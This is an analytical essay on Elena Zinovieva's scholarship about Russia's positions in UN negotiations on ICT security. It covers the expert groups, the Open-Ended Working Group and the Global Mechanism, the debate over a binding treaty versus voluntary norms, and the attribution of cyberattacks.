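# Elena Zinovieva on Russia's Positions in UN Negotiations on ICT Security

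## Who Elena Zinovieva is and how she studies the UN talks

Elena Zinovieva is a Russian political scientist who studies UN talks on how states may use information and communications technologies (ICT) against one another. She is a professor of world politics at MGIMO, the Moscow university that belongs to Russia's foreign ministry, and deputy director of its Center for International Information Security. She is also a professor at Moscow's Higher School of Economics, according to the author's note in Zinovieva (2024), *Cyber Diplomacy under Increased Competition Between the Great Powers*, where she sets out her method.

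Zinovieva's longest work is the 280-page book *International Information Security: Problems of Bilateral and Multilateral Cooperation* (2021), which builds on a 2013 monograph. Dmitry Fatykhov (2024) reviewed it chapter by chapter in *Theoretical and Practical Aspects of International Information Security under Current Conditions*. The book opens with theories of technology in world politics, where Zinovieva rejects the idea that technology alone drives history, and then covers threats and the actors behind them. Most of it surveys the forums where states discuss the subject, including the UN, the International Telecommunication Union, BRICS and NATO. It closes with international law, Russian policy documents and advice to Russian policymakers. Fatykhov was a degree candidate in Zinovieva's department, and his review is friendly, but he disagrees with her on one forecast. She hoped that the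 United States might have to give up its leading position in internet governance by a UN summit planned for 2025, which he thought too optimistic.

Her Center has close ties to the foreign ministry. Andrey Krutskikh, who once chaired the UN's expert group on ICT security, became the Center's director in 2017, and in 2020 he also took charge of the ministry's new department for international information security. Valeria Bulva, who wrote *Digital Diplomacy in Russia–Europe Relations* (2022) with Zinovieva, was the Center's assistant director. In *International Information Security* (2024), V. I. Bulva, apparently the same person, lists the foreign ministry as her employer.

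Zinovieva's language often follows the official line. When the UN Convention against Cybercrime was in the news, she told TASS, the Russian state news agency, that Russia was "an intellectual leader" in the field, and she spoke of "our proposed approach". Her view of Washington has also changed with US–Russian relations. In one article on her author page at the Russian International Affairs Council, a Moscow think tank that the foreign ministry helped to found, she calls a joint US–Russian draft resolution "a new milestone". In another, written after bilateral contacts broke down, she accuses the United States and its allies of trying to "hijack the agenda".

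Zinovieva is a scholar who largely defends Russian policy. Her texts are good evidence of how people close to that policy argue for it, but not of what Russia's delegation has instructions to accept. A reader who wants to know that has to go to the delegation's statements and drafts. Her distance from the negotiations does let her write things that a diplomat in New York would be unlikely to say. In *Prospective Trends in the Formation of an International Regime for Information Security*, an article from about 2016, she advised Russia to favour regional arrangements because they would give it more control over the rules in the post-Soviet space and remove the threat of "colour revolutions" stirred up through social networks.

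### The UN talks in brief

The UN talks go back to a Russian draft resolution on developments in information and telecommunications "in the context of international security", which the General Assembly adopted without a vote in December 1998. The printed text is dated January 1999, which is probably why Fatykhov gives 1999 as the starting year. The resolution invited governments, without creating any obligations, to send the Secretary-General their views on the problem, how to define the basic terms, and whether the world needed international principles.

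The next step was a Group of Governmental Experts, or GGE, a small committee that by Zinovieva's count has included between 15 and 25 states over the years. Each state names an expert, the group meets behind closed doors, and it can issue a report only if every expert agrees. A report therefore carries weight because rival powers have all agreed to it, but a single government can block one. This happened in 2017, when the group "produced no recommendations, no findings", as the American political scientist Martha Finnemore told Zinovieva in an interview (*Talking Past Each Other*, 2019).

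An Open-Ended Working Group (OEWG) also works by consensus, but any of the UN's 193 member states can join. Russia proposed the first one on ICT security in 2018, and the UN ended up with two parallel groups that year. Zinovieva counts the launch and survival of these talks as an achievement of Russian diplomacy.

### "Information security" and "cybersecurity"

Russian officials and scholars say "information security" where Americans say "cybersecurity". Both terms cover threats such as malicious code in a power grid, but the Russian term also covers foreign social media campaigns that don't involve breaking into a computer.

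Zinovieva distinguishes "cybersecurity" from "information security" by what each term covers. "Cybersecurity" means protecting computer networks. "Information security" includes protecting the equipment and software, but also what she calls the social and humanitarian side of the information society, which in practice means content and its effect on public opinion. For example, the threats listed in an agreement that Russia and China signed in May 2015 include the use of ICT to interfere in a state's internal affairs, to undermine its sovereignty or its political and economic stability, and to stir up ethnic or religious hatred.

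A government that treats unwelcome opinion as a security threat can present censorship as defence. Zinovieva herself reports that the United States and the EU long refused to discuss Russian proposals for this reason. Her own explanation of the American position is less charitable. She says that the United States, as the leading power in ICT, had no interest in restricting itself. According to Fatykhov, she adds in her book that Washington adopted a wider view of the threat after the alleged foreign interference in the 2016 presidential election. This is partly right, since the United States did begin to treat foreign influence over social media as a matter of national security. But a government can worry about covert foreign campaigns without accepting the rest of the Russian list, and "political stability" is a much vaguer thing to protect than an election.

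Zinovieva writes that the UN experts avoided the quarrel by using neither vocabulary and settling on phrases such as "ICT in the context of international security" and "malicious use of ICT". She calls this a fragile compromise. It let the talks continue without anyone having to decide whether they should cover content.

### The life cycle of norms

Zinovieva submitted *Cyber Diplomacy* in October 2022. The journal accepted it on 2 December 2022 but only published it in the fourth issue of 2024, which a library catalogue dates to 1 September. The footnotes cite web pages visited in August 2024, but the latest events the article discusses are from 2022, so it is best read as a text of 2022. When she wrote it, the UN had not yet adopted the Global Digital Compact, and nobody knew what body would succeed the OEWG.

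She takes her framework from an article that Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink published in 1998. A norm, in this literature, is a shared standard of proper behaviour for a given kind of actor, here states. Finnemore and Sikkink divide its career into three stages:

- **Emergence.** "Norm entrepreneurs", people or organisations with a cause, propose a standard and try to win others over.
- **Cascade.** Once enough states have joined, others follow quickly, partly from conviction and partly because staying out has become embarrassing.
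- **Internalisation.** States take the norm for granted and stop arguing about it.

Zinovieva uses the scheme to describe two cycles. In the first, the United States was the entrepreneur, and the norm it promoted, a global internet without state borders, failed. China had pursued digital sovereignty, meaning state authority over the networks and data on its territory, since 1996, and Russia and later the EU adopted versions of the same aim. She cites a 2022 report in which the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, conceded that the American vision had not come true and probably never would. In the second cycle, rival entrepreneurs offered rules for a divided internet.

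Zinovieva describes the place of the ICT security rules in this new cycle in two ways. In her introduction, she puts the norms at the stage of "discussion and emergence". In her conclusion, she says the main norms "have already been formulated" in GGE reports and General Assembly resolutions, and that states disagree only about how to develop and apply them. These descriptions are consistent if she means that the norms have been written down but states have not yet committed to them. Even so, the scheme fits awkwardly, because she says norms acquire an institutional form in the cascade stage, and rules that the whole General Assembly has endorsed would seem to have one.

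Zinovieva writes that the important step towards a cascade would be a UN document that makes the norms binding. She wants states to move in stages from making norms to making law, ending with the convention that Russia first proposed in 2011. She wants this because, in her view, the United States picks convenient norms and institutions and builds up rules among its allies. Her example is the Declaration for the Future of the Internet, which the United States issued with 61 other countries in April 2022. She points out that its supporters make up less than a third of the UN's members. Finnemore and Sikkink thought that cascades rarely start before about a third of states have joined, so the comparison suits her theory, though she does not say so. A treaty open to all, she argues, would leave states less room to choose. She fears that without one, a clash in cyberspace could escalate to the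 use of conventional weapons or even weapons of mass destruction.

The theory does not support the claim that a binding text has to come first. Finnemore and Sikkink wrote that norms usually have to become part of international rules or organisations before they spread rapidly. But they added that this was not a necessary condition, and that the rules may come after this "cascade" has begun. Women's suffrage spread from country to country with little international law behind it. About 60 states supported a ban on landmines by mid-1997, and support then grew rapidly before the treaty was signed in December.

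Zinovieva's own article contains two more counterexamples. She notes that the EU's 2016 data protection regulation became a model for legislation in many other countries, though no UN treaty required them to copy it. The second is digital sovereignty, which by her account displaced the American idea of a borderless internet because states practised it. She regards the UN documents that mention sovereignty over ICT as lacking legal force, so the norm she cares about most has done rather well without a convention. She could fairly reply that attacks are a harder case than data protection or border controls, because a state can endorse restraint in public and break it in secret, though secrecy would be a problem for a treaty too.

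### Finnemore on firms and practice

Zinovieva had raised a version of this objection herself three years earlier, when Finnemore visited MGIMO in September 2019 and Zinovieva interviewed her for the university's journal. Zinovieva cited a 2017 essay in which, as Zinovieva read it, Finnemore held that talks between states matter less than how practice develops, and asked whether that made the UN groups unimportant.

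"It depends on who is doing the practicing," Finnemore answered. She then turned to engineers and companies, which the question had hardly touched on. Their decisions about how to build hardware and software determine what anyone can do on a network. She said that more than 90% of internet infrastructure is in private hands, and that governments often forget they neither own nor build it. She gave no source for the figure, though the general point is not in dispute. Asked whether the norm entrepreneurs in this field were states, business or civil society, she said "all" of them, and mentioned Microsoft's campaign for a Geneva Convention for cyberspace and groups that lobby for privacy.

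Zinovieva takes the opposite view in *Cyber Diplomacy*. She writes that private and non-profit initiatives generally follow the lead of states and promote norms with similar content, and she cites the same Microsoft proposal as one example. Fatykhov finds the same view in the 2021 book, where companies mostly serve as conduits for state interests on hard security.

How much this matters depends on the norm. Her focus on states is reasonable for rules about leaving hospitals and power stations alone, because only governments can order their own armed forces and intelligence services to do so. But a rule about reporting software flaws, or about keeping hidden functions out of products, can't work unless the companies that write the software cooperate. Microsoft's proposal also fits her description poorly, because the company was asking governments for a binding agreement when its own government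 did not want one.

Finnemore could imagine norms starting in one sector, such as protection for banks' networks, and spreading as other industries ask for the same. She could also imagine states agreeing on general rules first and filling in the details later, but she doubted that this broader route would work soon. "The current climate makes me worried about the broad norms," she said, though she added that she was not good at predicting. A general UN convention is about as broad as a norm can get, and the political climate has worsened a good deal since 2019.

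### What has stayed constant since 2014

Zinovieva wrote about policy before she brought theory into her work. Zinovieva (2014), in *Analysis of Russian Federation Foreign Policy in the Field of International Information Security*, reviewed Russia's initiatives since 1998. She wrote that more than 130 states were developing programmes for cyberwar. She argued that states needed rules of conduct and a demilitarised information space because attacks are hard to trace and a victim might strike back with conventional weapons. Her work eight years later describes nearly the same danger and remedy.

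In her other article of that year, *International Cooperation on Information Security*, Zinovyeva (2014) concluded that states could draw on their experience of security cooperation in other high-technology fields, such as space. She was already looking for models in agreements between governments, but the comparison with space also shows the limits of such models. When states concluded the Outer Space Treaty in 1967, only a handful of governments could reach orbit, and they controlled nearly everything that flew there. Finnemore describes the opposite situation in her point about who owns the networks.

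Her methods have changed more than her conclusions. She based an earlier article, *Global Internet Governance*, on the theory of global governance. Around 2016 she was writing about international regimes, with nuclear non-proliferation as the closest parallel, and she expected new forms of cooperation involving both states and non-state actors. By 2022 she gave non-state actors only a marginal role. Her view of how far the talks had progressed changed less. In the 2016 article she placed them at the agenda-setting stage, which is close to the "emergence" stage described in *Cyber Diplomacy*.

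## The dispute over which UN body should negotiate

The fifth Group of Governmental Experts ended in June 2017 without a report. Its 25 members disagreed over how a state may respond to a cyberattack, including whether it may invoke the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter (Gavrilovic, Grottola and colleagues, *OEWG and Cybersecurity Negotiations at the United Nations*, 2025).

In her article on the breakdown of US–Russian contacts, Zinovieva writes that the UN convened six expert groups and that four of them produced reports, but she doesn't say what stopped the other two. Alex Grigsby of the Council on Foreign Relations is blunter, writing in *The United Nations Doubles Its Workload on Cyber Norms* that Russia had "played a significant role in blocking" the 2017 report and had then cited the lack of a report as proof that the old format no longer worked.

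### Two groups instead of one

In autumn 2018 Russia drafted a resolution calling for another GGE, then changed it to call for an Open-Ended Working Group. Its representative told the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament and international security, that a GGE was an "exclusive club". The United States and its allies objected that the Russian text quoted selectively from earlier GGE reports. They also disliked a passage, taken from a 1981 resolution, that gives states a "duty" to abstain from "hostile propaganda". They proposed a new GGE instead, with two consultation sessions for governments that had no seat in it.

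The Assembly adopted both resolutions in December. According to Tolstukhina, an analyst at the Russian International Affairs Council, 32 states backed Russia's text and 35 backed that of the United States. She counted 77 states that voted for both, including India, South Africa and Indonesia. Grigsby reports that some of these governments would have preferred a single text but thought a small group of experts and a large group of generalists could complement each other.

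Zinovieva asked Finnemore in 2019 whether the existence of two groups was a sign of division or of growing interest. "I think both," Finnemore said, adding that states still disagreed deeply about "who should be sitting at the table". Zinovieva then pointed out that the United States, which had long argued that companies and civil society should help govern the internet, was now backing a closed group of government experts. This was a fair point, but the Russian alternative, the OEWG, was less open than it sounded. Mráz and Filipová (2026), in *Regular Institutional Dialogue*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, write that the first OEWG's formal sessions excluded the vast majority of non-governmental participants.

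In the same interview, Zinovieva said that "as far as I know" Russia had proposed dividing the work between the two bodies. The OEWG would look at how international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war, applies to cyber warfare, and the GGE would develop norms of responsible behaviour.

The mandates, as Grigsby and Tolstukhina summarise them, don't match the split she described. Under Russia's resolution, the OEWG was to develop the norms further, consider how international law applies, and study whether the UN should hold a regular dialogue on the subject. Under the American resolution, the GGE was to study how international law applies and how to get states to comply with the existing norms. Both groups therefore dealt with both subjects, and their emphasis was nearly the reverse of what she described. The split would also have been an odd proposal from Russia, since Cuba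 and Nicaragua, two of the OEWG's firmest supporters, object to any application of humanitarian law to cyberspace. She may have been reporting an idea that diplomats had raised informally.

The OEWG adopted its report by consensus in March 2021, two months before the GGE did the same, although Grigsby had expected agreement among 193 states to be much harder than agreement among 25. He also worried that only large missions in New York could follow two groups at once, and this concern proved better founded. Mráz and Filipová write that the strain on smaller states was one reason many governments later called for a single forum.

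### The joint resolution of 2021

By late 2020, before its first OEWG had reported, Russia had already put through a resolution for a second one to run from 2021 to 2025. Fifty states, including the United States, voted against the resolution in the First Committee.

A year later, Russia and the United States submitted a joint draft. Presidents Putin and Biden had agreed in Geneva in June 2021 to resume talks on ICT, and by autumn their security councils had held four rounds of expert consultations. The draft's title combined the titles of the rival resolutions. It had 107 co-sponsors, and the First Committee adopted it by consensus.

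Zinovieva and Zinchenko, a historian at her Center, wrote about the draft before the full Assembly had considered it. They called it "a significant step forward" in bilateral cooperation and said it took Russia's priorities into account. They also stressed that, under the resolution, the OEWG's work "may well result in a binding UN document".

This overstates what the text says about a treaty. The PIR Center's *Importance of Russian-U.S. Resolution on Information Security* (2021), an analysis from a Russian think tank, describes the relevant paragraph as a compromise. The paragraph reaffirms the value of voluntary norms, then mentions additional binding obligations "if appropriate". Since the OEWG worked by consensus, any government that thought a treaty inappropriate could prevent one. The wording left open the possibility of a treaty, which Russia wanted, but committed nobody to negotiate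 one.

The PIR Center saw the resolution's clear support for the second OEWG as the main point. The United States had voted against that group a year earlier but now accepted it as the only UN negotiation on the subject. This was a more solid success for Russian diplomacy than the treaty clause, though Zinovieva and Zinchenko emphasize it less.

The cooperation lasted only a few months. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States withdrew from the bilateral arrangements. Zinovieva writes that it did so "under the pretext" of the war.

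### "Hijack the agenda"

In 2020, France, Egypt and other states proposed a Programme of Action, a permanent UN body to help governments carry out the norms they had already agreed. (In *Cyber Diplomacy* Zinovieva dates the proposal to 2018 in one place and to 2020 in another.) In December 2022 the Assembly adopted a French resolution supporting the proposal and, on the same day, a Russian one supporting the OEWG. By Mráz and Filipová's account, the French text provided for a conference in 2026 to found the new body. The Russian text called on states to work out all such proposals inside the OEWG, by consensus. Consensus would have given every state, including Russia, a veto over what came next, whereas a conference might have gone ahead without Russia.

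In this dispute, Zinovieva accuses the United States and its allies of trying to "hijack the agenda". Russia had spent two decades promoting rules of responsible behaviour at the UN, and as she sees it, the United States was now taking up the subject and steering other countries towards Western proposals. She attributes the American interest to growing vulnerability in a multipolar digital world. But this interest wasn't new in 2022, because the United States had helped draft the voluntary norms in the 2015 GGE.

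Zinovieva concedes that the French resolution contains several points that Russia has promoted for 20 years: it gives the UN the leading role, recognises the results of the expert groups, and accepts that states might adopt new binding norms in future. In her account, the long-term aim divides the two sides, since Russia wants a convention and the West insists on voluntary norms.

If so, the dispute over institutions was largely about the treaty. Mráz and Filipová come close to saying this when they find that even the name a delegation chose for the future body usually showed whether it wanted to implement existing rules or write new ones. Russia had reason to worry that a permanent body devoted to implementation would never negotiate a convention.

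"Hijack" is still a strange word for it, because it suggests that the agenda belonged to Russia, which had itself proposed a rival to the established format in 2018. The Programme of Action also had support outside the West. Egypt co-wrote it, Argentina and South Korea spoke for it, and the French resolution had 74 sponsors, compared with 28 for the Russian one.

Her tone towards the Programme of Action later hardened. *Cyber Diplomacy* describes it neutrally, as a permanent body for putting the agreed rules into practice. *International Internet Governance* (2025), a Russian textbook that Zinovieva edited and partly wrote, calls the French initiative an attempt at "substitution" that would replace the OEWG with a format convenient for the West and help to legitimise the military use of ICT. It also says that most countries support the Russian approach. The passage reuses sentences from *Cyber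 Diplomacy*, so she probably wrote it.

The votes that Mráz and Filipová collected show something more complicated:

| Year | Resolution | Main sponsor | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | First OEWG | Russia | 119 | 46 | 14 |
| 2018 | New GGE | United States | 138 | 12 | 16 |
| 2020 | Second OEWG (First Committee vote) | Russia | 104 | 50 | 20 |
| 2022 | Support for the OEWG | Russia | 112 | 52 | 8 |
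| 2022 | Programme of Action | France | 156 | 7 | 14 |

Each Russian text received more votes for than against, but on the two occasions when the Assembly also considered a Western-backed alternative, the alternative did better. Russia's proposals also drew about 50 votes against, several times as many as the alternatives did. Zinovieva's earlier article fits the voting record better when it notes that many countries "back both Russian and Western approaches" because they don't want to take sides.

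### The OEWG during the war in Ukraine

Zinovieva argues that the OEWG proved useful after the invasion. Bilateral contacts had been cut, but Russian and American officials still dealt with each other on ICT there. She thinks this contact matters because a state that blames the wrong government for a cyberattack could set off an escalation. She writes that the UN played the same role during the Cold War for strategic stability, the effort to keep the nuclear powers from attacking each other.

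The group survived and adopted three annual reports and a final report between 2022 and 2025, all by consensus, which few people would have predicted in March 2022.

The claim that the working group is a channel of communication between two hostile powers is more doubtful. A group with 193 members that meets for a few weeks a year can't do much in a crisis. Zinovieva's article describes a better instrument, the direct line that Moscow and Washington agreed to set up in 2013. The Obama administration used it in October 2016 to contact Moscow about the hacking of American political organisations. The Cold War comparison has the same weakness, since the 1963 hotline and the main limits on nuclear arsenals came from agreements between the two superpowers.

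The OEWG's nearest equivalent is the Points of Contact Directory, a list of officials whom governments can contact about a cyber incident. Russia proposed it, and the UN launched it in May 2024. Even the meetings in New York became harder for Russia to take part in. In July 2025 its delegation protested that the United States, as host country, had discriminated against its members, "including its leadership", and that some Russian experts had not been admitted.

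Zinovieva also complains that Western states repeatedly tried to divert the group from its mandate to what she calls the "special military operation". She describes the mandate as drawing up rules of behaviour, but according to Gavrilovic and colleagues, it also included studying existing and potential threats and how international law applies to states' use of ICT.

Western governments could point to an attack that concerned both the invasion of Ukraine and ICT security. In May 2022 the European Union, Britain and the United States publicly blamed Russia for an attack on the satellite company Viasat, which had cut off users in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe about an hour before the invasion. If they were right, Russia had broken norms it had sponsored, and a group set up to discuss threats and rules could hardly ignore that. Russia denies carrying out such attacks and says that accusations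 need proof. Speeches about the invasion as a whole were harder to fit into a mandate on ICT, and Zinovieva has a point about those.

Non-Western states also brought up actual wars. In 2025 the Arab Group told the OEWG that ICT had been used to directly violate humanitarian law in the Middle East. El Salvador regretted that the final report had lost a passage on the combined use of ICT and conventional weapons. Both statements are in the United Nations' *Compendium of statements in explanation of position* (2025), which records what governments said when they adopted the report.

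### The final report and the Global Mechanism

The two resolutions of 2022 again raised the prospect of parallel bodies, which most delegations wanted to avoid. In 2023 the OEWG's members agreed that its successor would be a single permanent body, and in July 2024 they settled most of its structure. By then Russia had accepted the idea of a permanent body. Zinovieva's textbook went to press in March 2025 but still presents the choice as between a third term for the OEWG and the French plan. Slow printing doesn't fully explain this, because the same chapter covers the UN cybercrime convention of December 2024.

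The OEWG adopted its final report on 11 July 2025, and the General Assembly formally established the Global Mechanism in December. The Mechanism holds a plenary session every year and a review conference every five years. It has two thematic groups, one for specific security problems and one for capacity-building, which means helping poorer states protect their networks.

Russia did well on procedure. The Global Mechanism takes its decisions by consensus, and any state can still object to the accreditation of a non-governmental organisation. In *Statement by the Deputy Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation*, Vorontsov (2025) praised the consensus rule for covering "both political and procedural matters". But at the OEWG's first meeting in June 2021, Gavrilovic and colleagues report, Russia had suggested dropping the consensus requirement for procedural questions. It probably came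 to value the rule more after the votes of 2022, when it could no longer count on winning.

France and its partners got a permanent body whose full title includes "advancing responsible State behaviour", and largely got the working method they wanted. Russia, China and Singapore had proposed organising the thematic groups by subject, while France, Germany and the EU wanted groups that would examine a practical problem from every side. The first of the two groups follows the model proposed by France, Germany and the EU. The EU traced the single permanent mechanism back to the French proposal of 2020, and the United States welcomed the prospect of "meaningful progress on implementation".

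Nobody was fully satisfied. Australia regretted that the passage on international law didn't mention human rights law and that access for non-governmental organisations had not improved. Egypt called the lack of a thematic group on international law "very alarming", and added that its interest in existing law did not rule out a binding instrument. Egypt co-authored the Programme of Action, so its openness to a treaty is hard to reconcile with Zinovieva's portrayal of the plan as a Western device.

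Russia joined the consensus but complained that the report had left out a number of its ideas. It said the Global Mechanism would focus, "among other issues", on new legally binding norms, and repeated its call for a convention. Switzerland read the report differently and wanted the Global Mechanism to begin by implementing what states had already agreed. By October, Vorontsov described capacity-building as the priority and spoke more cautiously of "the possibility of developing legally binding agreements".

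Zinovieva has made no known comment on the final report or the Global Mechanism, and the textbook is her latest known text on the dispute. The outcome doesn't fit the "substitution" that the textbook warned of, because the permanent body that France wanted now operates under rules that Russia defends.

The Global Mechanism held its organisational session in March 2026 and elected Egriselda López, El Salvador's ambassador, as chair for two years. Russia did not block her appointment but expressed "deep disquiet" about the process. According to Digital Watch's *UN launches Global Mechanism on ICT security, elects chair for 2026–2027*, the UN's disarmament office had asked states to approve López by a silence procedure, in which a proposal passes if nobody objects by a deadline. Russia called this "unauthorised". López said she wanted "concrete results" from existing commitments. In *The UN's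 New Global Mechanism on Cybersecurity*, published that month by a European think tank, Rupp (2026) called the body a compromise with many open questions.

The first plenary followed in New York from 20 to 24 July. Russia again pressed for binding agreements, asked for improvements to the Points of Contact Directory, and proposed cyber exercises under UN auspices for developing countries. This account comes from *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026) by NAIIS, a Russian association that supports the convention, so it may emphasise Russia's role more than other delegations would.

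The old argument about who should take part also came up. At an online meeting three days before the plenary, López said she intended to involve non-governmental organisations in the thematic groups as well. NAIIS called her position "debatable", although it had spoken at the meeting as a non-governmental organisation.

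## Binding treaty or voluntary norms

Russia still asks for binding agreements on ICT security because the rules states have worked out at the UN are voluntary. The fullest list, with 13 rules, is in the UN General Assembly's *Developments in the field of information and telecommunications* (resolution 73/27, 2018), the Russian text that created the first OEWG. Most of these rules come from a list of 11 that the Group of Governmental Experts drew up in 2015.

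| Resolution 73/27 | What states should do | 2015 list |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Cooperate to make ICT more stable and secure | a |
| 1.2 | Back up accusations, and weigh all relevant information after an incident | b (in part) |
| 1.3 | Not knowingly let anyone use their territory for wrongful acts, and not use proxies | c (in part) |
| 1.4 | Exchange information and help prosecute criminals and terrorists | d |
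| 1.5 | Respect human rights online, including privacy and free expression | e |
| 1.6 | Not damage critical infrastructure in breach of international law | f |
| 1.7 | Protect their own critical infrastructure | g |
| 1.8 | Answer requests for help when another state's critical infrastructure is under attack | h |
| 1.9 | Keep the supply chain for ICT products trustworthy | i |
| 1.10 | Try to stop the spread of malicious tools and hidden functions | i |
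| 1.11 | Encourage people to report software flaws | j |
| 1.12 | Leave other states' emergency response teams alone, and not use their own for attacks | k |
| 1.13 | Give companies and civil society an appropriate role | none |

In *Cyber Diplomacy*, Zinovieva says that the resolution has 11 norms, but in her article on US–Russian relations she says 13. The correct number is 13. The 2015 report has 11, but Russia's drafters split its item i in two and added a rule about the private sector from an earlier expert report.

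Her examples are more misleading than the count. In both articles she illustrates the list of 13 rules with principles such as sovereignty, the peaceful settlement of disputes and the ban on force, but none of these is on it. They appear in the resolution's preamble as principles of the UN Charter, so they already bind every member state. Two of her other examples, respect for human rights (rule 1.5) and the rule against unproven accusations (rule 1.2), are on the list. The experts of 2015 had put the sentence about accusations in their section on international law, not among their 11 norms, and the Russian drafters moved it into the list of rules.

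### Responsible behaviour and state responsibility

"State responsibility" is a legal term, unlike the similar-sounding "responsible behaviour". A state bears responsibility under international law when conduct attributable to it, such as that of its own officers, breaches an obligation. It must then stop the breach and repair the damage. The injured state may also take countermeasures, which are proportionate steps, short of force, that would otherwise be unlawful.

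Ignoring a voluntary norm has no such consequences. Under rule 1.11, a government behaves irresponsibly if it discourages researchers from reporting a flaw in widely used software, but no other state can claim compensation for that.

Resolution 73/27 mixes the language of obligations and voluntary norms. Most of its rules use the word "should", but at the start of rule 1.2, states "must" meet their obligations regarding wrongful acts attributable to them. Read literally, rule 1.6 adds no new prohibition on damaging critical infrastructure, because it covers only acts that already violate international law.

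Writers on both sides also blur the distinction between binding rules and voluntary norms. Zinovieva says the voluntary norms flow from the UN Charter, which makes them sound more binding than they are. *Confronting Reality in Cyberspace* (2022), a report by an American task force at the Council on Foreign Relations, lists "state responsibility" as one of the 11 voluntary norms.

### Russia's draft convention

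Russia has proposed a UN convention on international information security in three versions, dated 2011, 2021 and 2023, according to the PIR Center's *International Information Security and Russia's National Interests*. It sent the third to the Secretary-General with Belarus, North Korea, Nicaragua and Syria, as recorded in the UN document *Letter dated 15 May 2023*. Russia circulated a further update in December 2024.

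The 2023 text, the Russian Federation's *Updated Concept of the Convention of the United Nations*, is an outline of about nine pages, with numbered principles instead of treaty articles. The sovereignty principle would allow each state to secure its "national information space" and manage its "information and cultural space" under its own laws. States would not threaten or use force against one another's ICT infrastructure, or use ICT or "hostile propaganda" to interfere in each other's internal affairs. They would settle disputes by negotiation, mediation or other peaceful means, including consultations between the national agencies that deal with computer attacks.

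The drafters cite earlier UN documents for most of these principles, which presents the treaty as consolidating what states have already accepted. Some of the citations don't support this. For the right to manage "cultural space", the drafters cite paragraphs of resolution 73/27 on the Charter and on sovereignty over ICT, neither of which mentions culture. Another item, which lists as a threat any information that harms a state's "spiritual, moral and cultural environment", has no citation.

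The draft convention also prohibits "force," its most important term, without defining when a computer attack amounts to force. It would not fill a gap that Russia's own delegation has pointed out in the existing rules. In *Statement by Representative of the Russian Federation Ms. Irina Tyazhlova*, Tyazhlova told the OEWG that there were no criteria for classifying computer attacks as armed attacks.

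### The argument for turning norms into law

Zinovieva bases her argument on the fear that a clash in cyberspace could escalate into a wider war. She holds that the threats are growing and that non-binding norms are "insufficient" to deal with them. In *The Role of BRICS in the International ICT Security Regime* (2024), she and Ignatov add that where several sets of rules compete, states can choose which obligations to fulfil.

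Zinovieva's staged route to a convention builds on the existing list of norms, which she and Ignatov call a "soft-law step". States could refine the rules as technology changes.

Other Russian scholars, Shitkov, Polyakova and Smirnov (2025), make a similar case in an article on the formation of an international regime for information security. They argue that mistakes in military matters have such serious consequences that the rules need strict and detailed wording, and they point to nuclear arms control as a regime that works. But they grant that voluntary norms already help keep the peace by shaping what states expect of one another.

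In her article on US–Russian relations, Zinovieva notes that the leading cyber powers have had no major clashes, and she infers that states treat the use of cyber weapons as a "red line". This weakens her case for a binding treaty. If she is right, states have held back for years without one, presumably because they feared retaliation. She could answer that deterrence fails when a government blames the wrong attacker. That is a serious point, but it supports hotlines and better forensics at least as much as a convention.

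The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that states that break voluntary norms would keep binding ones. Pavlova, Painter and Ashton-Hart (2026), in *Has Russia Overplayed Its Hand in UN Cyber Negotiations?*, call this "illusory" because Russia and others routinely violate binding law too. The UN Charter's ban on force did not prevent the invasion of Ukraine, and a convention that repeats the ban for computer networks is unlikely to work better. A treaty could still be useful if it gave victims a remedy, such as an independent investigation or a court with jurisdiction, but Russia's outline includes neither.

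### The Western reply

Painter was the State Department's senior cyber diplomat until 2017, so his article with Pavlova and Ashton-Hart is a good guide to the Western position. They report that most UN members opposed a treaty, partly on the grounds that international law already applies to ICT. A new treaty might even imply that older ones, such as the Geneva Conventions, do not apply to it.

In Resolution 73/27, which Russia drafted, the General Assembly confirmed that international law, and in particular the UN Charter, applies to the use of ICTs. But states still disagree on how it applies. For example, they dispute whether an intrusion that causes no damage violates the sovereignty of the state where the computers are. Russia is right that there are gaps, though a treaty of general principles would leave most of them open.

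Zinovieva reports only one Western objection, that technology changes too quickly for treaties, and it is one of the weaker ones. A rule against cutting off a city's electricity doesn't depend on which software the attacker uses, and Western governments still support a cybercrime treaty from 2001. Pavlova and colleagues reply that legislators had decades of experience with computer crime before they wrote that treaty, whereas norms for states are still developing. This is a better argument, though it weakens every year as states gain experience.

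The fear of censorship is better founded. The Russian outline protects free expression but allows restrictions "in accordance with the legislation" to protect national security, public order or morals. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights allows restrictions for the same purposes, but only if they are necessary as well as lawful. The Russian drafters cite the covenant but omit the necessity test. Without that test, and with harm to the "spiritual" environment listed as a threat, a government could present almost any ban on foreign news as compliance with the treaty.

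Verification is another problem. The Council on Foreign Relations' task force explains that inspectors could count missiles, which take years to build and are hard to hide. A cyber weapon is often just knowledge of a flaw in code. States develop such tools quickly and in secret, and no inspector could confirm that a government had given them up. The task force concludes that traditional arms control is practically impossible for cyber weapons.

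The Russian outline avoids part of this problem because it mostly restricts what states do with ICT rather than what they possess. But verifying a ban on attacks requires finding out who carried them out. The outline proposes a verification mechanism under UN auspices and leaves its details to the negotiations. Until those details are settled, the treaty's enforcement depends on attribution, the issue on which Russia and the West disagree most sharply.

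### Who attacked the power grid?

Western governments practise political attribution, publicly naming the state they hold responsible for an incident, usually based on intelligence they publish only in part. Zinovieva writes that Russia insists on legal attribution and rejects sweeping accusations, partly to build trust between states. In her view, the West wants to make political attribution a norm so that it can pressure its rivals. She and Ignatov also warn that without common rules, states try to shift blame for incidents onto their adversaries.

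The danger of blaming the wrong state is real. The malware that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics contained code that imitated a North Korean group. Two years later, American prosecutors charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack. Tyazhlova warned the OEWG about such "false flag" operations, and Moscow denies responsibility for this one.

Suppose a cyberattack in winter shuts down substations in a country called Northland and leaves a million people without power for six hours. Investigators find malware previously used by a hacking group linked to the army of a neighbouring country, Southland. Some of the servers involved are in Southland.

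To make a political attribution, Northland's government only has to be convinced that Southland was responsible. It can say in a joint statement with its allies that Southland has broken the norm on critical infrastructure, without revealing its sources. It can also expel diplomats, charge individual hackers in its own courts and restrict trade where its treaties permit. These measures are unfriendly but lawful, so Northland can take them without proving a violation of international law.

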